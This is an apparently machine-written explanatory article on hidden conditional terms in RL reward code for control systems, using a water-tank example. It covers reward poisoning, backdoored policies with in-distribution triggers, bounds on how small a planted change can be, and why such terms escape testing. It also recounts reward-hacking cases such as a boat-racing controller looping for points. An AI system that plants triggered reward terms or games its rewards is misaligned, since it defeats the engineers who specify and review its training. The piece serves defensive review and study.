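# Hidden terms in hand-written and language-model-generated reward code for control tasks

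## How a controller is trained from reward code

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program to make a sequence of decisions. Engineers use it to build controllers, such as programs that move a robot's joints or reroute power through an electricity grid. An engineer writes reward code, which scores each step the controller takes in a simulator, and a training algorithm adjusts the controller to increase the total score, so nobody writes the controller's rules by hand. The trained controller therefore reflects whatever the code rewards, which can include something the task never called for. A hidden term is a part of the reward code that the written specification does not ask for and that changes the reward only when some condition on the state holds. Whether such a term matters depends on how training turns scores into behavior.

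### States, actions and returns

At each step, a controller observes the state, meaning the readings that describe the system at that moment, and takes an action. The simulator returns the next state and a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, and the trained policy is the controller. Control engineers call the environment the plant and use costs instead of rewards (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*).

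Training aims at the return, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away is weighted at about 35% of an immediate one. Murphy notes that discounting by γ amounts to assuming a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. A γ of 0.9 therefore gives a horizon of roughly ten steps.

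A toy water tank illustrates how discounting affects a decision. The tank has three states: normal level, high level with a maintenance flag off, and high level with the flag on. A run can start in any of them, and the discount factor is 0.9. At normal level, each step earns 1 and the level stays normal. At high level, the controller can either drain, which earns 0.8 and returns the level to normal, or hold, which earns 0.95 and leaves both the level and the flag unchanged. These are the intended rewards, meaning those the written specification calls for, and they don't depend on the flag.

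Comparing the two actions takes two more definitions. The value of a state, V, is the return that a policy can expect from that state onward. The value of an action in a state, its Q-value, is the expected return from taking that action once and following the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy the two fit together like this, with s′ standing for the next state:

Q(s, a) = r + γV(s′), and V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) available in s

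If the next state is partly random, V(s′) becomes an average over the possible next states. At normal level the reward is 1 at every step forever, so V = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Draining at high level is then worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8. Holding for one step and then draining is worth 0.95 + 0.9 × 9.8 = 9.77.

| Level | Maintenance flag | Action | Reward | Next level | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
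| Normal | – | any | 1 | normal | 10 |
| High | off | drain | 0.8 | normal | 9.8 |
| High | off | hold | 0.95 | high | 9.77 |
| High | on | drain | 0.8 | normal | 9.8 |
| High | on | hold | 0.95 | high | 9.77 |

So the best policy drains regardless of the flag's value, even though holding gives a higher immediate reward. The margin is only 0.03 and depends on the discount. With the same rewards and a discount below 0.75, holding forever is better.

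### Training in a simulator

The arithmetic above used the tank's rules directly. A training algorithm usually has no such rules to work from and must estimate Q-values from steps it tries out. The simplest version, Q-learning, keeps a table with one estimate for each state and action, and after every step corrects the entry it has just tried:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

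The bracketed term is the gap between the new estimate from the latest step and the old estimate, and the learning rate η sets how much of that gap to close. The policy usually takes the action with the highest entry, but occasionally picks one at random so that the algorithm keeps sampling actions that have low estimates.

Suppose that every entry for the tank starts at zero, the learning rate is 1, and training updates all the entries together in sweeps, each using the estimates from the previous sweep. After the first sweep, holding leads draining by 0.95 to 0.8, because the estimates don't yet include future reward. As the estimate for normal level rises toward 10 (1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on), the estimate for draining rises with it, and on the fifth sweep it exceeds the estimate for holding for the first time, 3.895 to 3.890. If training stopped after four sweeps, the controller would hold,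 even though the reward code is correct.

Real systems have far too many states for a table, so engineers use a neural network instead. Some algorithms train the network to estimate Q-values. Others, called policy gradient methods, train it to choose actions directly by adjusting its parameters in the direction that raises the expected return. Either way, the result can fall short of the best policy. In *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) used proximal policy optimization, a common policy gradient method, to train a network on a small simulated grid without surprise line outages. On episodes held back from training, the trained controller kept the grid running for 87% of the time steps on average, against 21% for a controller that never intervenes. A simpler controller simulated every available action one step ahead and chose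 the one that gave the lowest maximum line load. It finished every episode but took about 370 milliseconds per decision, compared with two for the trained network.

### Reward code as a sum of terms

The obvious reward for many tasks is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), point out that algorithms can find such a sparse signal hard to learn from, and that practitioners often replace it with a denser one that says something at every step. (Adding terms to speed up learning, without meaning to change the task, goes by the name of reward shaping.) The usual form, which *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) writes out in general terms, is a weighted sum:

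r(s, a) = w₁r₁(s, a) + w₂r₂(s, a) + … + w_N r_N(s, a)

Both the weights and the functions need tuning.

RL2Grid, a benchmark for controllers of electricity transmission grids, has a reward of this kind. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, built it with people from three grid operators: RTE in France, 50Hertz in Germany and National Grid ESO in Britain. A controller runs a simulated grid for a month in five-minute steps. Depending on the task, it either switches lines and rearranges connections inside substations, or changes how much power the generators produce. Its reward has three terms:

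- survival: a fixed positive amount for every step the grid stays up, scaled by the length of the episode;
- line overload: the spare capacity on the transmission lines, which goes negative when lines carry more than their limit, with a fixed penalty for each disconnected line;
- cost: a charge for changing the generators' schedule and for energy lost on the way.

Marchesini and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for each term. For the switching tasks they chose 0.1 for survival, 0.3 for overload and 0.3 for cost, and for the generator tasks they raised the cost weight to 0.6. They also searched over the discount and chose 0.9, the lowest of three candidates. With five-minute steps, that gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in a month-long episode.

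Other controllers are trained with much the same reward terms. The reward for the grid-frequency controller in *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) gives weight 1 to each of two tracking errors, the drift in frequency and the area's deviation from its scheduled power balance. Operating cost has weight 0.1, and violations of line and voltage limits have weight 10. For robots, the *Rewards* documentation page of mjlab, a simulation toolkit, lists ready-made terms that include a survival bonus and penalties for motor effort, for power use, and for abrupt command changes, which strain hardware.

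The weights are hard to compare because the terms have different units. In *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026), the penalty for changing generator output is 0.02 per megawatt and the penalty for changing a voltage setpoint is 20 per unit, where one unit is the grid's nominal voltage. The second weight is a thousand times the first, but a 50-megawatt change and a 5% voltage change both incur a penalty of 1, which equals the bonus for surviving a step. Code outside the reward functions can also scale the terms. By default, mjlab multiplies every term by the length of the simulation step.

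There is also no single right set of terms for a given job. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) notes the wide variety of rewards in grid control, and van der Sar and colleagues tabulate them for a series of competitions on the same simulator. One entry gave only a reward of 1 for each step survived. Another summed four weighted terms, for operating costs (30), overloads (200), distance from the grid's reference layout (20) and spare line capacity (3). Conditions are also common, so a term that applies only in some states is not odd in itself. Several entries used a formula that changes once the most heavily loaded line reaches 95% of its limit, and mjlab's penalty for joint positions is zero until a joint passes its limit.

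The tank's intended rewards fit the same pattern, with a survival bonus, an energy charge for the pump and a small penalty for leaving the level high:

```
reward(state, action):
    in_service  = 1
    pump_energy = 0
    over_limit  = 0
    if state.level is "high" and action is "drain":
        pump_energy = 1
    if state.level is "high" and action is "hold":
        over_limit = 1
    return 1.00*in_service - 0.20*pump_energy - 0.05*over_limit
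```

Draining scores 1 − 0.20 = 0.8 and holding scores 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, as the specification requires. The state includes the maintenance flag, but the code never reads it.

### Who writes reward code, and who checks it

Reward code is mostly written by the people who train the controller, usually by trial and error. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest reward function that way. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, still describe the work as largely restricted to experts. But a good deal of reward code comes from other sources. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* is a shared file of common reward functions for that robot simulator, and its copyright line credits the project's developers as a group. An engineer who uses one of these functions may never have met the people who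 wrote it. Domain experts contribute requirements, as the grid operators did for RL2Grid. Search scripts pick weights, and lately language models write whole reward functions.

People also revise reward code often. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a simulated moon-landing task so that the reward agreed with a domain expert's preferences. Participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average when they could see a score for that agreement, and 50 times when they could not. The reward may need retuning if anything else in the training set-up changes. Booth and colleagues compared thousands of reward functions on a small grid-world task and found that their ranking under one discount, learning rate or algorithm was largely uncorrelated with their ranking under another. In the tank example,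 lowering the discount from 0.9 to 0.7 turns a controller that drains into one that holds.

Reward code probably gets less scrutiny than the controller it produces. This is an inference from working habits, since none of the studies cited here counted reviews. Teams deploy the controller without its reward code. In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, the penalty for limit violations only guides training, and a separate safety layer enforces the limits on the live grid, so a reviewer with limited time has good reason to start with the safety layer. Reward weights can also look like ordinary settings. Marchesini and colleagues list theirs in the same table as the batch size and learning rate, and chose the values that performed best. Some teams do not document the reward. Van der Sar and colleagues had to recover it from published source code for several grid controllers, and their comparison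 omits any controller whose reward they could not determine.

People do check the outcome, but it is a weak test of the reward. In a second study by Booth and colleagues, 30 experts chose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for a grid-world task simple enough to work out by hand. Of these experts, 53% wrote a reward function whose optimal policy did not match the task they had in mind. In the moon-landing study, the practitioners without the agreement score could still see the return that their weights gave to each recorded landing. Controllers trained on their final weights touched down on the pad in 20% of trials, compared with 63% for the group that had the score. With 11 people, the size of that difference is very uncertain, though its direction is what one would expect.

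Booth and colleagues observe that practitioners often use the reward function itself to measure success. A controller that collects an unintended bonus then gets a higher return and appears to perform better. Some teams, however, measure success separately from the reward. RL2Grid, for example, reports the share of the month for which the grid stayed up.

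## What makes a reward term hidden

A reward term is hidden if the specification does not call for it (the specification test) and it changes the reward only when the state meets a condition, called the trigger condition (the condition test). Passing the condition test alone doesn't make a term hidden, since many ordinary reward terms apply only in some states.

One extra branch gives the water tank a hidden term:

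```
reward(state, action):
    in_service  = 1
    pump_energy = 0
    over_limit  = 0
    if state.level is "high" and action is "drain":
        pump_energy = 1
    if state.level is "high" and action is "hold":
        over_limit = 1
    total = 1.00*in_service - 0.20*pump_energy - 0.05*over_limit
    if state.level is "high" and state.flag is "on" and action is "hold":
        total = total + 0.05
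    return total
```

Holding at high level with the maintenance flag on now scores 1.00 instead of 0.95. Draining used to score 0.03 more than holding in that state, so the extra 0.05 changes the best action from draining to holding.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) has a convenient notation for this kind of difference, the gap Δ(s, a) between the reward in use and the true reward. With the specified reward standing in for the true one, the tank's gap is zero at normal level and looks like this at high level:

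| Maintenance flag | Action | Specified reward | Coded reward | Gap Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | drain | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| off | hold | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| on | drain | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| on | hold | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The gap is a better guide to hidden terms than the text of the code. Suppose an engineer deletes the new branch and instead applies the over-limit penalty only in states where the flag is off. The code then contains no bonus, only a slightly narrower penalty, but it still returns exactly the rewards in the table, so both versions contain the same hidden term.

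The specification test has a precedent in software security. *CWE-912*, an entry in the catalog of software weaknesses that the US nonprofit MITRE maintains, describes hidden functionality as functionality that is "not documented, not part of the specification" and not reachable through an interface obvious to users. The entry lists industrial control systems among the technologies it applies to. The definition for reward code omits the interface condition because a hidden term can be visible to anyone who opens the file.

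The test needs a specification, and many projects barely have one. Where the code is the only record of what the team wanted, a reviewer has nothing to compare it with. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined ten papers that trained driving controllers. Only one fully described its reward, discount, time step and rules for ending a run. All eight teams that explained how they had designed the reward had tuned it by trial and error.

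Shaping terms raise a related problem because specifications seldom mention them. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of 19 driving papers used shaping, such as a penalty for changing lanes. Read strictly, the definition makes every undocumented shaping term hidden if it applies only under a condition, even if the engineer meant well. Engineers can avoid this by adding a line to the specification that names the term and its purpose.

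### Four things that look similar

A reward function can be wrong in general without containing a hidden term. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that ends in a crash halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven ranked the crash higher. That fault is in the specification, which the code may implement correctly. Other general errors depart from the specification during normal operation. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark of deliberately broken controllers. One of its faults cuts the reward for a large treasure from 10 to 1.5, and any run that reaches a large treasure exposes the error. The boundary between general errors and hidden terms is therefore partly a matter of degree, and depends on how much of normal operation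 the trigger condition covers.

In reward hacking, a policy exploits a reward that its designers wrote in good faith. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose reward counts visible clutter, so it might hide things in the wrong cabinets. The formal definition is broader. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), following earlier work by Skalse and colleagues, defines two reward functions as a hackable pair if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected return under one function and lower it under the other. The tank's two rewards meet this definition. Starting at high level with the flag on, draining is worth 9.8 under either reward. Holding forever is worth 0.95/(1 − 0.9) = 9.5 under the specified reward and 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 under the altered one, so the two rewards rank the policies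 in opposite order. Because the definition covers only the returns, and not how the two functions came to differ, a reviewer still has to check the specification to separate a hidden term from a good-faith mistake.

Someone can also tamper with rewards after correct code has computed them. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models an adversary who sees each state, action and reward and passes the learner a different number. It measures the adversary's effort by the total size of the changes. In *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024), the adversary has broken into the training machine and alters recorded observations and rewards after each episode. Reward poisoning is any deliberate change to the rewards a learner receives, so it includes both of these attacks and any hidden term that someone plants on purpose. If a reviewer reruns the reward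 code on the logged steps, tampering will usually make the results differ from the logged rewards, but a hidden term won't, because both sets of numbers include the same 0.05.

The last lookalike comes from research on backdoored policies, which behave normally except under a trigger condition chosen by an attacker. In much of that work, the attacker adds the trigger to the controller's observations. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) gives the example of a three-by-three-pixel patch in the corner of an image. In *Angel or Demon* (2026), one trigger makes the motion sensor of a simulated hopping robot report a body angle of 5. Rathbun and colleagues assume in their theory that states with the trigger never occur in normal operation. To set off such a trigger, someone has to interfere with the sensors while the controller is running.

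The tank's maintenance flag needs no interference, since a technician turns it on as part of the job. Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, call a pattern that the environment can produce by itself an in-distribution trigger. They built a small maze in which the reward changes only when the controller sees lava squares that form a cross or a T. The changed reward function rewards only stepping into that lava, so it contains a hidden term. They suspect that such triggers are harder to detect, because detection methods typically look for anomalies and these observations are normal. The value of a reading doesn't always show whether a trigger comes from interference or from the environment itself. Another example in *Angel or Demon* forces a lunar lander's leg sensor to read 0, which is presumably also what it reads whenever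 the leg is off the ground.

### Forms in code

An explicit branch, as in the tank, is the easiest form to spot. A clip, which caps a number at some limit, can have the same effect without any "if", because it changes nothing until the number passes the limit. Rachum and colleagues list clipping as a fault and give the example of a grid where it removes the difference between treasures worth 10 and 1. If the tank's penalty grew with the water level, a clip could give an overflow the same penalty as a slightly high level.

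A sign or unit error in a term that is usually zero affects the reward only under certain conditions. An overheating penalty with the wrong sign has no effect during normal operation but rewards overheating when it occurs. Suppose the specification sets a limit of 80 °C, and an engineer enters it as 176, the Fahrenheit equivalent, while the simulator reports Celsius. The penalty is then missing between 80 and 176 °C, and the reward below 80 °C is unaffected.

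A term's weight can also depend on how long training has run, often for good reasons. Knox and colleagues suggest that a collision penalty could start small, so that the controller doesn't just learn to stay parked, and rise to its true value as the driving improves. The trigger condition is then a stage of training, so this form fits the definition only if the state includes the training clock. It seems right to include it, since the reward code reads it. A reviewer who looks only at the final weights would find the specified reward, even if training stopped before the schedule reached those weights.

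Some reward code stores information between steps. For example, mjlab's penalty for abrupt changes of command compares each command with the previous one. Such code could also give a bonus only after the tank's level has been high for several steps in a row. A table with one row for each state and action, like the one for the tank, cannot represent this bonus unless the state includes the number of consecutive high steps.

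Ends of episodes are a common place for mistakes. Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) at every step, where Φ is any function that scores states, and it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Over a run of T steps the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The controller can't affect the first state, so the shaping is harmless as long as Φ is zero at the last state. *μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) catalogs real faults drawn from 2,787 posts and code changes by developers, and one of them is a nonzero potential at the last state. This fault adds an extra reward that depends on where and when the run stopped.

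A similar mistake can occur in the training algorithm. At the last step of an episode, the learning target should be just the reward r. If the programmer forgets to mark the end, the target becomes r + γV(s′), as though the run continued. With a discount of 0.9 and an estimated value of 10 for the state after the end, the controller learns from 9 units of reward that do not exist. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that one-line errors like this often make learning worse without crashing the program. The reward code is correct here, but a reviewer looking only at what the controller learned would have trouble telling this error from a hidden reward term.

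### Hard cases

Suppose a specification requires a large penalty whenever pressure passes a level that the plant reaches once in ten years. Tests may never trigger the penalty, but it isn't hidden, because someone with authority asked for it. The change to the tank's reward code may not be hidden either. Perhaps technicians don't want the pump to start while they are working on it, so the specification waives the over-limit penalty while the flag is on. In that case the altered code is correct and the original has the bug.

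A forgotten debugging line counts as a hidden term. An engineer might add the 0.05 term to check that the simulator registers the flag, see the number change in a log, and forget to remove the line. MITRE's entry on hidden functionality includes developers' shortcuts as well as malicious code.

A term that the designers knowingly chose is not hidden, even if nobody foresaw its effect. OpenAI once trained a controller on a boat-racing game whose score came from hitting targets along the course. The controller circled to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race, and scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. This is reward hacking, because the designers knew what they were rewarding and had chosen it. The tank's branch is just as easy to read, but it is hidden if nobody specified it.

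The hardest case is an effect that no single line produces. Suppose the tank's over-limit penalty uses the level gauge, the energy charge uses the pump's power meter, and the simulator reports a normal gauge level during maintenance because a technician disconnects the gauge on the real tank. Each choice is defensible, but together they remove the penalty for holding when the flag is on, which gives the altered reward table again. The definition has to cover this case, and it does if reviewers apply the tests to the reward that the code returns, since a reviewer can approve every line and still miss a hidden term.

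OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a comparable error in training a language model on human ratings. A code change flipped the signs of both the reward and a second term, the KL penalty. Flipping only the reward's sign would usually have produced gibberish. With both signs flipped, the model wrote fluent text of the kind that the raters had been told to score lowest. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only when it had finished. This was not a hidden term, because the flipped signs applied at every step, but it shows how two errors can combine to produce behavior that looks deliberate.

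### Accident or intent

Security researchers often make intent part of the definition. Thomas and Francillon's *Backdoors* defines a backdoor as an intentional construct that compromises a system's expected security. MITRE's *Logic/Time Bomb* entry covers code "designed to disrupt" a product when a certain time passes or a logical condition is met. There are good reasons to follow them. An accidental term needs a fix, but a planted one also calls for an investigation into who wrote it and what else they worked on. Intent also affects where the term is likely to be. Ordinary testing has some chance of running into an accidental term, which could be anywhere, but a person who plants one can choose a condition that the tests leave out.

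The counterargument is that the controller learns the same thing from the 0.05 whatever the reason for it, and that intent is very hard to establish. Thomas and Francillon themselves accept that a planted bug and an accidental one can be technically indistinguishable. They also concede that evidence from version-control logs, which may show who added a line and when, relies on human intuition and does not prove intent.

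They do treat some backdoors as intentional from their form alone, such as a hard-coded password that skips the login check. It is difficult to think of an innocent reason for such a password, but conditional rewards are common in reward code, so form alone doesn't show intent there. The tank's branch could be sabotage, leftover debugging code or a maintenance exception that nobody wrote down. When a language model wrote the code, there may be no author to ask about the intent.

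So it seems better to leave intent out of the definition. Similarly, the hidden functionality entry in MITRE's catalog doesn't require malice, and embedded malicious code is a narrower entry beneath it. A reviewer can use the specification and the code to establish that a term is hidden. If there is also evidence that someone planted the term, the case is reward poisoning, and a controller that learned to respond to the term is a backdoored policy.

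## When an added term changes the trained policy

A hidden reward term doesn't necessarily change the controller. When the tank's maintenance flag is on, draining scores 0.03 higher than holding. An extra 0.02 for holding therefore doesn't change the best policy, but an extra 0.05 makes holding the better choice. Other terms can be very large without changing the best policy, because they later subtract whatever reward they added.

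### Shaping that cancels out

Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, so the controller gains reward by reaching a state with a higher potential Φ and loses reward by moving to one with a lower potential. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a policy is optimal with such a term if and only if it is optimal without it.

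The proof uses the cancellation described earlier. For a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the shaped return is

(r₀ + γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(r₁ + γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(r₂ + γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every potential after the first cancels. In a run that never ends, with a discount below 1 and bounded potentials, the leftover at the far end shrinks to zero, and what remains is

shaped return = G − Φ(s₀)

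Shaping therefore lowers every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The argument holds for any starting state and any first action, so every Q-value in a state s drops by Φ(s) and the differences between actions don't change. Klassen (2016) adds, in the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that nearly optimal policies therefore stay nearly optimal.

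Suppose someone gives the tank's high-level, flag-on state a potential of c and every other state a potential of zero. Draining leaves that state and subtracts c, so it is worth 9.8 − c. Holding adds 0.9c and subtracts c at each step, so holding once and then draining is worth 9.77 − c, and holding forever is worth 9.5 − c. All three values fall by c, so their order is the same whether c is 0.05 or 1,000. If the specification doesn't mention this term, the term is hidden by the definition above, but it doesn't change the best policy.

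Ng and colleagues also showed that the potential form is necessary when the designer has no knowledge of how the environment behaves. Without that knowledge, any other transformation, apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor, may make a worse policy optimal. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, by Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, notes this condition in a footnote.

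The 0.02 bonus shows why the qualification matters, because no potential produces it and it is still harmless in this tank, where the gap is 0.03. In a plant with a gap of 0.01, the same line would change the best action. To add 0.02 for holding, the flag-on state would need a potential of −0.2, since a step that stays put adds −0.1Φ. The bonus adds nothing for draining, so the normal state would need a potential of about −0.22. Each step that stays at normal level would then add about 0.02, but the bonus adds nothing there. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result to the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies. A reviewer can clear a term in potential form without knowing the plant, but any other term needs a calculation for the plant in question.

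If the run does end, the leftover γᵀΦ(last state) can change the best action. Suppose the tank's controller could also shut the plant down when the level is high, which ends the run with a reward of 0. Draining is far better, with a return of 9.8. But if the code gives the shut-down state a potential of 11, shutting down collects 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 and becomes the best action. Setting Φ to zero in every end state removes the problem.

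Klassen states this end condition only for tasks without discounting. In the discounted version of the theorem, the end state is an ordinary state where the run stays forever. The shaping term subtracts (1 − γ)Φ at every step there, and the discounted sum of these subtractions exactly cancels the leftover amount. Training software usually stops adding rewards when the episode ends, which omits these subtractions, so in practice the condition matters with discounting too.

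### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known example of shaping going wrong comes from Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which a controller had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that they first rewarded the controller for driving toward the goal and did not punish it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 meters in radius around the starting point. On each lap it earned reward while heading toward the goal and lost none while heading away.

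Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives +100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 for every step toward the goal. This changes the total reward for one step forward and one back from −2 to +1, so without discounting the controller does better by going back and forth forever than by finishing. If the added term is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each position toward the goal, a step forward still adds 3 but a step back subtracts 3, so the round trip again totals −2.

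Harutyunyan and colleagues measured the effect on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the far corner. They gave a bonus for every move right or down, since those moves lead to the goal from anywhere. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes, the learner with this bonus got worse as training went on, because it had found a loop that kept earning the bonus. They then converted the bonus into potentials learned during training. The learner with these potentials reached good performance much faster than one with no bonus.

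Harutyunyan and colleagues also tested a plain bonus on balancing a pole on a moving cart, where it did less damage than on the grid. The aim in this task is to keep the episode going for as long as possible, so a loop that keeps earning the bonus is not a serious problem. The bonus still changed the optimal policy, because a controller that keeps the pole perfectly upright earns none of the bonus for correcting a lean.

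A hidden term can work in the same way as the bicycle's reward and the boat-racing score, though neither of those is a hidden term. If the controller can repeatedly collect a conditional reward with no matching penalty, that reward can outweigh the task.

### The action gap

The action gap is the return lost by taking the second-best action once and acting optimally afterwards. In the tank's flag-on state it is 9.80 − 9.77 = 0.03. A bonus for holding changes the best action if it exceeds that gap, but what the controller does next depends on whether it can collect the bonus again. The table gives the value of three plans under several added terms, with the best plan in the last column.

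| Added term in the flag-on state | Drain now | Hold once, then drain | Hold forever | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9.80 | 9.77 | 9.50 | drain now |
| 0.02 for every step of holding | 9.80 | 9.79 | 9.70 | drain now |
| 0.05 for every step of holding | 9.80 | 9.82 | 10.00 | hold forever |
| 0.04 for the first step of holding only | 9.80 | 9.81 | 9.54 | hold once, then drain |
| potential of 0.05 | 9.75 | 9.72 | 9.45 | drain now |

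With a bonus of 0.05 per step, the tank stays full whenever the flag is on, and the intended return from that state falls from 9.8 to 9.5. The once-only bonus delays draining by one step and lowers the intended return by 0.03. (The state must then include a record of whether the bonus has been given.) Either bonus changes the policy only above 0.03. At 0.031 per step, holding forever returns 9.81, compared with 9.8 for draining, so a change of 0.001 in one weight is enough to switch the controller from draining at once to never draining.

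If one episode in 1,000 starts at high level with the flag on and all the others start at normal level, the average intended return falls by only 0.0003, from 9.9998 to 9.9995. Ordinary variation between episodes would easily hide that drop. If returns have a standard deviation of 1, a team would need about 90 million test episodes of each controller to see it at two standard errors.

### What a small term can buy

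The tank's loss of 0.3 looks large next to a bonus of 0.05, but the bonus accumulates. Held forever, it adds up to 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5 in return. There is a general rule here, and it is easy to derive. Let A be the best policy under the intended reward and B the best policy after someone adds a term. Since B is best under the altered reward,

intended return of A + added term collected by A ≤ intended return of B + added term collected by B

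Rearranging gives

intended return lost by switching to B ≤ added term collected by B − added term collected by A

A bonus can't reduce the intended return by more than the total bonus the policy collects. In the tank, the policy loses 0.3 of intended return and collects a bonus of 0.5. If the bonus at each step is between 0 and b, the loss can't exceed b/(1 − γ). A small term can therefore only lead to behavior with nearly the same intended return as the behavior it replaces.

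A larger penalty for holding shows this. Suppose that holding at high level overflows the tank, and that the specification raises the over-limit weight from 0.05 to 5. Holding for one step now gives a reward of 1 − 5 = −4. Holding once and then draining has a value of −4 + 8.82 = 4.82, and holding forever has a value of −40. The action gap grows from 0.03 to 4.98. The bonus of 0.05 raises the value of holding forever only to −39.5, so the controller drains immediately, as it should.

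One limit on the protection is the horizon. With a discount of 0.99 instead of 0.9 and the original weights, the same bonus of 0.05 can add up to 5. Under the intended reward, draining returns 99.8 and holding forever returns 95, but the bonus raises the return from holding to 100. The controller therefore holds and loses 4.8 in intended return.

A term also needn't be small to be hard to notice. Suppose the code for the overflowing tank applies the over-limit penalty only when the flag is off. The penalty's weight is 5, as specified, but the coded and specified rewards differ by 5 in the flag-on state. Under the coded reward, holding forever returns 10 and draining returns 9.8. The intended return from that state falls by 49.8, but if one episode in 1,000 starts there, the average falls by only 0.05, or half a percent. The high stakes in that state didn't keep the policy from changing, because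 the missing penalty was as large as the stakes.

The rule also uses the specification's own numbers to measure indifference. In the first version of the tank, the specification subtracts 0.05 per step while the level is high, and a controller that never drains the tank loses 3% of its return. If a full tank during maintenance could injure a technician, that penalty is far too small, and a small bonus can outweigh it.

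### How large a change has to be

For a task with a finite table of states and actions, theory can give a minimum size for any change to the reward that produces a particular policy. *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (Huang and Zhu, 2020) studies an adversary who falsifies the costs that a Q-learner receives, always by the same amount for the same state and action. The result also applies to a hidden term in reward code that depends only on the state and action, because such a term is just as consistent.

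Huang and Zhu start from the fact that if no entry in the cost table changes by more than δ, no Q-value changes by more than δ/(1 − γ). For the adversary's preferred policy to become the best one, the Q-values have to move at least as far as the nearest Q-table in which it is best. Huang and Zhu multiply that distance by (1 − γ) and call the result the radius of the robust region. No falsification inside that region can produce the adversary's policy.

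The measure of distance is left general, but the natural choice for this argument is the largest change in any single entry. In the tank, the adversary's policy would be to hold when the flag is on. Holding is worth 9.77 and draining 9.80, so the nearest table in which holding catches up raises the value of holding and lowers the value of draining by 0.015 each. The distance is therefore 0.015, and the radius is 0.1 × 0.015 = 0.0015.

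That figure is safe but very loose. If the adversary may change every reward in the tank, the change has to reach 0.015. At that size, raising the reward for holding and lowering the rewards for draining and for normal level makes both options worth 9.65. If only the reward for holding changes, the threshold is the familiar 0.03. The bound is loose because it allows for a change of δ at every step to move a Q-value by 10δ and assumes all of this movement closes the gap. Much of it doesn't; for example, adding the same amount to every reward raises all the Q-values equally and leaves the gaps unchanged.

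Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, bounded the necessary change from both sides. Their adversary can edit the rewards in a stored data set before the learner uses it, and knows the learner's algorithm. Let Δ be the amount by which the target action falls short of the best alternative in the state where it falls short most, plus a small margin that avoids ties. Measured by the largest edit to any one reward, the smallest sufficient change lies between

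½(1 − γ)Δ and ½(1 + γ)Δ

With the margin near zero, Δ in the tank is 0.03, and the bounds are 0.0015 and 0.0285. The lower one equals Huang and Zhu's radius, and the true value of 0.015 lies in between. (The threshold of 0.03 for the bonus alone is slightly above the upper bound. That bound assumes the adversary spreads the change over the whole table, and the bonus changes one entry.)

Ma and colleagues also proved that in a task with a finite table of states and actions, an adversary can teach any target policy by altering the rewards, though some policies need larger changes than others. They found that the total amount of editing grows with the size of the data set, because the adversary has to alter many records. The same isn't true of a term in the reward code, because one line applies to every step of training, however long the run is.

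### Controllers for linear systems

Many industrial controllers come from a different framework, linear-quadratic control. The next state is a linear function of the current state x and the control u, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic in x and u. The best controller has the form u = Kx + k, where K is a matrix and k is a fixed offset.

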